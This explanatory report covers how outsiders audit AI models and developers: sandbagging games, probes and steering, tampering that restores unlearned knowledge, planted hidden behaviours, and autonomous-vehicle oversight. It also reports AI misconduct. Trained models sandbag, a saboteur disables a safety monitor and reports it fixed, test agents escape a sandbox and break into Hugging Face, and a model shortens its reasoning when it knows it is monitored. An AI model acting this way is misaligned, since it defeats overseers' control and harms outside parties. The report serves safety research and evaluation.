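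AI agents can replay the game many times because each run starts afresh. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel with the same tools and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, so extra effort alone tripled it. Anthropic also developed the agents on this game, so both figures may be higher than they would be on a new one.

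Anthropic calls the interpretability tools and the training-data search "key" to winning. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. Access to internals can sometimes make up for missing training data. Agents with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, have since beaten baselines at finding the cause of this model's misbehaviour without seeing its training data. But these translations can be false. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims, but found that training the autoencoder for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks.

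### Retraining a model that hides its ability

UK AISI ran a harder game on sandbagging, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were password-locked, meaning they performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret string. The other three were benign, but two had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion.

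A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging. In phase one, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on activations. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. The table gives the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
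| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the team had to assign a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and a benign model at most 50%. It classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, while coin flips would have got two or three right. After phase one, it declared that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It was also almost certain that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew was a copy of the model the team had been given as a trustworthy comparison.

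Cedar had fooled the blue team because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The blue team exposed it by retraining it. They picked a question that Cedar struggled with, took one correct answer from a stronger model, and trained Cedar on that answer repeatedly. When they reran the whole test, Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with the password. The extra 80 hours alone can't explain this, since 160 hours without retraining had led the team toward the wrong conclusion.

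The blue team ran out of time to retrain Oak on the hacking challenges. When Taylor and colleagues retrained it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so some of the gain was probably new learning. Retraining also improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Most models became almost unbeatable at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always made the same moves and they could copy the winning game.

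Retraining is therefore better at showing what a model can do than at proving that it was hiding something. Only the first matters for a certificate about capability, because an evaluator checking whether a model can write an exploit doesn't need to know why it failed the first time.

The method requires the evaluator to have a correct answer to a task of the kind being tested. Training on a different kind of task worked against Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not against Oak, and training the models to stop refusing worked on neither. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own and resists retraining.

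### Probes and steering

The blue team's probes did better in phase one than its final verdicts suggest. The team built each probe by telling a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, giving it true and false statements to make, and training a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It then ran the classifier on the model's test answers. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when the red team supplied the password.

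But the probes also fired on double negatives, as the red team had hoped, which produced false alarms on Baobab. Maple looked deceptive because the blue team had compared it with too narrow a sample of normal conversations. The final-layer probe didn't work at all on Oak, and the blue team disregarded those readings after running its own checks. The blue team could see that double negatives were setting off the probes, but it had no clean way to correct for them. It never trusted the probes enough to rely on them, even for Cedar. An auditor of a real model would face the same doubts, and would have no red team to reveal the answer afterwards.

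Steering, which Anthropic used to suppress awareness of tests, usually adds a fixed amount to the activations in some direction, such as towards honesty. This often fails to unlock a sandbagging model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that the lock opens only past a certain threshold, so a small addition has no effect. Setting the activations to the values they take when the model answers honestly worked much better. On eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94–101% of the missing performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

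A graft fitted on school science questions also released hazardous knowledge that a model was withholding, so an auditor may not need dangerous examples. But prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced sandbagging with a different direction, and an auditor may not know which one to look for. Making these grafts also requires access to the weights, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that fine-tuning already recovers hidden ability when an auditor has that access.

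### Tampering to estimate the worst case

Retraining can also test whether a developer has removed a dangerous ability. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained to forget hazardous biology. They used five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which alters a model's weights or activations. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of the subject. The table shows the scores for four of the eight unlearning methods.

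| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked, because the model still scored close to random guessing. Tampering brought back nearly all the knowledge. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and against six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. The last method in the table held up best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model had trouble writing fluently.

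Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could be used to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. UK AISI staff then used a private prompt attack that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

A fine-tuning result thus usually errs on the high side as an estimate of what a clever prompt could extract, though it was too low for five models. It can be far too high for a closed model, because users can't normally change the weights. For them, 28% may be closer to the truth than 66%. The 66% figure is the right one for a model whose weights are public or might be stolen. Adding tampering results to prompt results only modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from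 0.77 to 0.83.

All 65 models were derived from one small model, and many were successive checkpoints of the same training run, so their results are not independent. *TamperBench* (2026) collects such attacks and defences in one toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat the comparison on other models.

### Does seeing inside beat better prompting?

AuditBench is a much larger comparison than the human games. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They trained each version not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

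With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, compared with 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, using a wide variety of openings written by a helper model. It didn't look inside the model. Without the helper, the tool was no better than chat, and the agent never used it in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Two other prompting tools with helpers reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

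Tools that used the model's internals did worse. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with chat alone. Steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

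Individual cases can make a tool look better than it is. One group of models was quietly hostile to AI regulation, which the agent noticed in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can label, it succeeded in 8 of 16. Two of the prompting tools with helpers reached 15 of 16, so the autoencoder result is not clear evidence of an advantage for white-box access.

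Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behavior. The agent found it in 15 of 16 runs with a tool that makes the model write the user's next message, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

These results only partly support ordinary black-box testing, because the best tools need an interface that lets the tester bypass the chat format or write the start of the model's reply. A normal chat window allows neither, but a developer could offer such an interface without revealing any internals. The comparison also depends on the investigator. Haiku 4.5 often failed to act on useful evidence from the white-box tools, so a more capable agent might get more out of them.

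In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) isolated the value of the internal signal more carefully. They trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. Some auditors also saw the output of one tool on the same ten cases. Since the number of queries never changed, any improvement had to come from the tool.

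When the models did not explain their decisions, auditors who could only query them correctly predicted 75.0% of those decisions. The best tool, which traces how much each fact contributed to a decision, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders and most of the other tools made no reliable difference. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly detected which fact the model was reading and revealed little about whether that fact affected the decision.

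Some of the models had learned to explain their rules honestly, and asking them for their reasons gave 81.8% accuracy, better than any white-box tool. With models trained to give false reasons, asking lowered accuracy to 73.1%, while the best tool still reached 78.7%. White-box access therefore helped most when the model's own explanation was missing or false, which is the case that worries auditors. It also helped more when queries were limited, and the best tool's lead over queries alone grew to about 10 percentage points with three decisions instead of ten.

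The benefit can also depend on what the auditor is looking for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent audited 163 clinical models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped it recover racial bias, but steering made it markedly worse at recovering age bias, so an auditor who doesn't know which bias is present can't tell whether steering will help.

### Effort, data or internals?

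Auditors can learn a lot by reading transcripts carefully, even without access to a model's internals. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur switched off the monitor's detection of misaligned behaviour and reported the problem fixed. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher then classified all five models correctly within the allotted two hours.

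The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The researcher caught the other two by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. But nobody had trained these models to hide, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a "hidden goal" to sabotage Anthropic. The researcher also audits Anthropic's models before release, so an outsider might have taken longer.

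Black-box methods did far worse against a narrower behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to secretly favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. Otherwise they behaved normally. Five prompting techniques, with 30 answers per technique for each model, never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. Knowing the politician's name raised the best detection rate to 17%.

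Reading the training data gave a quick lead. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning a random sample of 100 were. When one example in eight was harmful, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, 1 of the 3 top-rated conversations was. Haiku missed many harmful examples, since a sample of 100 would contain about 12 at the higher rate, but an auditor needs only one to know where to look. These counts are small, and an attacker could write training data that looks innocent. Lamerton and Roger didn't test white-box tools, so their study can't show that access to training data is more useful than access to a model's internals.

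Of these forms of access, retraining has the strongest evidence. In experiments by separate groups, it recovered hidden or suppressed abilities, often raising scores by tens of percentage points, and testers had reached the wrong answer without it. Access to training data looks promising, but the evidence comes from a few flagged conversations and from games in which the auditors also had other tools. Pando, the most careful measurement of tools that only read a model's internals, found a gain of 3 to 5 points, and several experiments found no gain or a loss.

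More effort and better prompts often brought larger gains than that. Auditors should therefore compare any white-box tool with a black-box attempt made with equal effort. If a developer allows only a few days of testing, auditors will miss much of what black-box methods could find.

It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier models. Researchers planted nearly all these behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces, and most of the models were small. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a problem nobody planted, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages for no apparent reason. Translating the model's activations into natural language helped researchers find the training data responsible. A black-box tester could have noticed the replies but could not have traced them to that data.

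## Which risks cannot be seen in the finished model at all?

An auditor with a released model's weights and unlimited time could not tell whether someone had stolen a copy, because the copy would answer every query just as the original does. Theft matters because a thief can retrain the model, and safeguards that withstood every prompt may then fail after a few training steps.

Other claims concern the developer rather than the model's answers. A company may run models internally that it never offers to anyone else. Training may have rewarded bad behaviour that the final model rarely shows. When a monitor raises an alarm, the company's staff may stop the run or let it continue. AI may also be speeding up the company's research, which would make a safety assessment go out of date sooner than its readers expect.

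### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test measured how well models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full ability, and ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of material for their tasks. OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to May.

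| Date (2026) | Stage | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Training | Tried to get round the block on internet access and began leaving one another notes on a shared software server | No response reported |
| 26 May | Training and other research runs | Reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of the activity around this time |
| 26–27 June | Internal evaluation | Gained administrator access to the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
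| 4–7 July | Internal evaluation | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Internal evaluation | Got out through a new flaw and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Internal evaluation | Gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests, linked them to Hugging Face and told the public |

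OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to a research prototype that a small number of its staff used. The company did not intend to release this model, so no pre-release check would have caught it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation of Sol as published on 26 June, the day agents took over the server. That evaluation found a relevant warning sign, which was that Sol cheated unusually often. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tasks, so the cheating and the break-in probably have a common cause. But no test of Sol could have revealed that agents inside OpenAI were passing one another credentials, or that some staff had seen signs of it. Testing the public version would have made Sol look even safer, because that version runs behind filters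 and monitors that the agents in the evaluation lacked, and OpenAI believes its production guardrails would have recognised the incident as unsafe.

The first escape attempt came nine weeks before the break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that testing the final version could not have caught the incident, and asks for evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo is right about the timing, but access alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's employees had that access, and they noticed something in May and again in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, and some early signals could have triggered a faster response. An outsider whose only job was to look for such signals might have insisted that they mattered.

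The dates also show how well OpenAI's incident response worked, which nobody could have learned by querying a model. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### Rogue deployments at four companies

A few months earlier, METR had assessed one month of internal AI use at each of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. The assessment was not tied to any release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

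METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Tests of the models can provide evidence about means, and perhaps about motive. Opportunity depends on the company's security and monitoring, which outsiders can't measure by sending prompts. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would hold out well against efforts to find and stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

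The Hugging Face incident fits that forecast only loosely. The agents acted without permission for days and kept finding new ways in, but they did so inside test runs that OpenAI had started and could shut down.

Readers have to take some of the report on trust. The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It says the other redactions removed some interesting supporting detail, but nothing that relevant. Any company could also have left without notice before approving its material, so the public would not know if a fifth company had taken part and then withdrawn.

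METR acknowledges that, because it needs good relations with the companies, it was slow to contest redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It says it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. This doesn't undermine the main conclusion, which was itself unflattering, and the companies had no right to veto the report. But it does mean that the absence of criticism of one company is not evidence in its favour.

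### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI is doing much of the work to build better AI, dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Testing the finished model reveals little about this, since its answers do not show how long it took to build or whether people or AI did the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore relied on access to the company.

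Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

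The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The public data support an acceleration fairly well, but they don't by themselves establish that the pace has doubled.

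The cause is less certain, but METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument can't be defended given the results from unreleased internal models. An outside tester could have run every benchmark perfectly on every public model and still have missed the acceleration.

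But the public can't see a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed it. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable worry, particularly if the information shows how to make research faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say when they depended on redacted material. Bot Mutiny lists what it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

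Policymakers will want to know whether the acceleration is about to run into a bottleneck, and these gaps make that harder to judge. Mowshowitz understands from the report that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop it, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Readers who can't check the evidence can at least check whether the reviewers were independent. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion, so the assessment provides no evidence for or against the company on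 that question.

### Apollo's four claims about subversion

METR assessed what agents could get away with and how fast they were improving. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. Apollo holds that a developer must be able to confidently make four claims about its models before it can safely continue. Each claim needs different evidence, and querying the final model provides evidence mainly about the second.

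| Claim | Evidence needed | What the finished model can show |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert | Training tasks, scoring rules and records of which behaviour earned rewards | Traces of a bad incentive, if the model still acts on it |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest no propensity to subvert | Tests with good elicitation, and some measure of whether the model recognised them | A good deal, within the limits of the tests |
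| The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment | Logs of internal use, and proof that monitoring covered all of it | Nothing about what has already happened |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Readable chains of thought, and trials of the monitor on known examples | Whether its reasoning is readable in the test, if the tester can see it |

To check the first claim, a reviewer has to look at what training rewarded. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents received a task that was impossible without internet access, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to break out. A reviewer would check the training records to see whether it gained any reward by doing so. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in had also trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. It may have learned then that such routes bring reward, though OpenAI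 also trained it to be persistent, which could explain much of its conduct.

If a developer penalises every act of cheating that its graders notice, the model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat where graders don't look. Both versions could pass the same tests, so passing them would not show which one the developer has. METR therefore wants assessors to ask whether training could be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. Apollo Research suggests that a third party could review the sensitive details of a training run and publish only its conclusion about incentives.

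The third claim is very demanding because it says "never". If a developer's monitor flags no subversion in a million independent internal tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the rate of subversion. Attempts that the monitor misses weaken this bound, and if a model can avoid the monitor altogether, there is no bound. This is a practical concern. Bot Mutiny notes that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that had monitored the company's internal agents up to 21 July.

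The third claim is therefore no stronger than the fourth. To support the fourth, a developer could plant examples of subversive reasoning among ordinary records and count how many its monitors flag. But even a monitor that flagged every planted example would miss a model that had learned to leave such reasoning out of its chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra shortens its reasoning when told about a monitor, which is an early reason to check whether models learn to omit subversive reasoning.

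Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining all four areas, with limits on what they may see.

### What the assurance levels demand

An outside body that checks such claims also needs a way to say how far it has relied on the developer's word, and the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 provide one. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part of a company and draws conclusions about the whole. Anyone who had judged OpenAI's risk in June 2026 from GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have made this error.

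At AAL-1, the auditor mainly examines the properties of a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The relevant evidence can include training processes, governance records, interviews and compute allocation, which was the subject of the check that Anthropic cancelled.

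At the end of June, an AAL-1 auditor could have tested Sol, read OpenAI's account of its safeguards and reached a fair verdict on the model. An AAL-2 auditor could also have asked for recent security alerts from the research environment, which would have included the one from 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

METR's two assessments don't fit neatly into either level. They cover company-level risks and draw on far more than public information, as AAL-2 requires. But much of their evidence came from the companies, which also influenced what METR could examine or publish. The auditor would assume less at AAL-3 and still less at AAL-4.

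### Records and interviews can mislead too

A developer's documents can leave a false impression without the developer lying. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

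The public report's wording was defensible, but it made a narrow margin sound comfortable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

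Staff who are interviewed or surveyed may not know the answer, and they may share their employer's assumptions. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call responders could have sincerely told an auditor that the evaluation was safe to continue. Logs depend less on opinion, but capable agents may be able to alter them, especially with administrator access like that gained by agents at OpenAI. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and wants developers to treat the tools for observing them as critical to security.

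Deliberate deception by a developer is even harder to handle. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts and other material from Anthropic. The reviewers acknowledged that their practices would not be adequate if a developer tried to game the review.

An auditor can partly guard against this by choosing which records to see, interviewing people separately and comparing what they say with logs. Testing the model can also help. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research was too small, had poorly framed questions and gave little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted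 the conclusion because its own evaluations had since indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

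## How are autonomous vehicles checked while their makers keep secrets?

Self-driving car companies guard their software as closely as AI developers do, but a crash on a public road is hard to hide. Outsiders have therefore learned a good deal, without seeing the code, about how safely some of these cars drive.

### How many miles would be enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet that killed no one would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

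The distances grow quickly if the fleet has some failures and the tester wants to measure their rate or show that the fleet does better than human drivers.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
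| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, showing it from deaths would take 215 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

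*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that these calculations use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection is right for large improvements. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives about 177 million miles, which is less than a fleet that never killed anyone would need. The inaccuracy matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, because about 100 people would die over that distance.

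Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has almost reached the smallest of the mileage figures for deaths. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. With no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in 2013. A single death would raise the bound to 1.75. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's own comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, though few people would blame it for this one. Its mileage is still too low to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

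### What Waymo's crash record shows

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide better evidence. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure compares about 3 crashes with about 58 expected at the human rate. A count that small is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 9 crashes, would be a reduction of 85%.

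The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. It uses police records from the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. The conclusion does not depend on this correction, since without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

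The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, checked the record by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports on driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. For each of 736 incidents, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that 159 qualified or might qualify, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the rate for human drivers.

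| Area | Waymo's comparison: crashes with injuries, to June 2026 | IIHS comparison: crashes worth reporting to police, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All areas studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The columns cover different periods and kinds of crash, so their figures need not match. The Austin figure in the IIHS study also comes from a small sample. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the low San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Still, two methods with different weaknesses both showed a large overall reduction, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in these places.

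Injuries were lower partly because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts also point to Waymo's use of pre-mapped urban roads. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that a good average can hide concentrated risks, such as negligent driving in certain situations or a shift of risk from one group to another. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that a US insurers' association still needs credible data on the causes and costs of claims before its members can price automated miles differently.

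Being safer than the average human driver is also a modest standard, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says its crash record does not establish whether the cars are "safe enough". The company decides whether they are before each release, using its own safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo for mileage and on the companies for crash descriptions. How far anyone can check this information depends on the regulator.

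### Three ways to regulate a secret system

No US federal agency tests how well a self-driving car drives before it goes into service. Makers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and force recalls afterwards. Covington's *Federal vehicle safety at midyear* (2026) describes several bills in Congress that could create a national framework for autonomous vehicles, but none had become law as of June 2026.

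NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days to report a crash involving a self-driving car if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing. Companies report many lesser crashes monthly. The rules apply if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software handed over control at the last moment. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

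A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential:

- the version of the automated system
- whether the car was within its operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which its maker intends it to drive itself
- the written account of what happened

NHTSA receives all three, but the public may see none of them. When they are withheld, outsiders cannot tell whether a car crashed in conditions it was supposed to handle. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the written accounts, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. They want NHTSA to forbid complete redaction and to make companies report their mileage. No federal rule currently requires mileage reports, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the current system could not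 support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged and plans to make it a permanent regulation. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything need not appear in the data.

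California adds a check before release. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV can question the applicant and later suspend the permit. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule.

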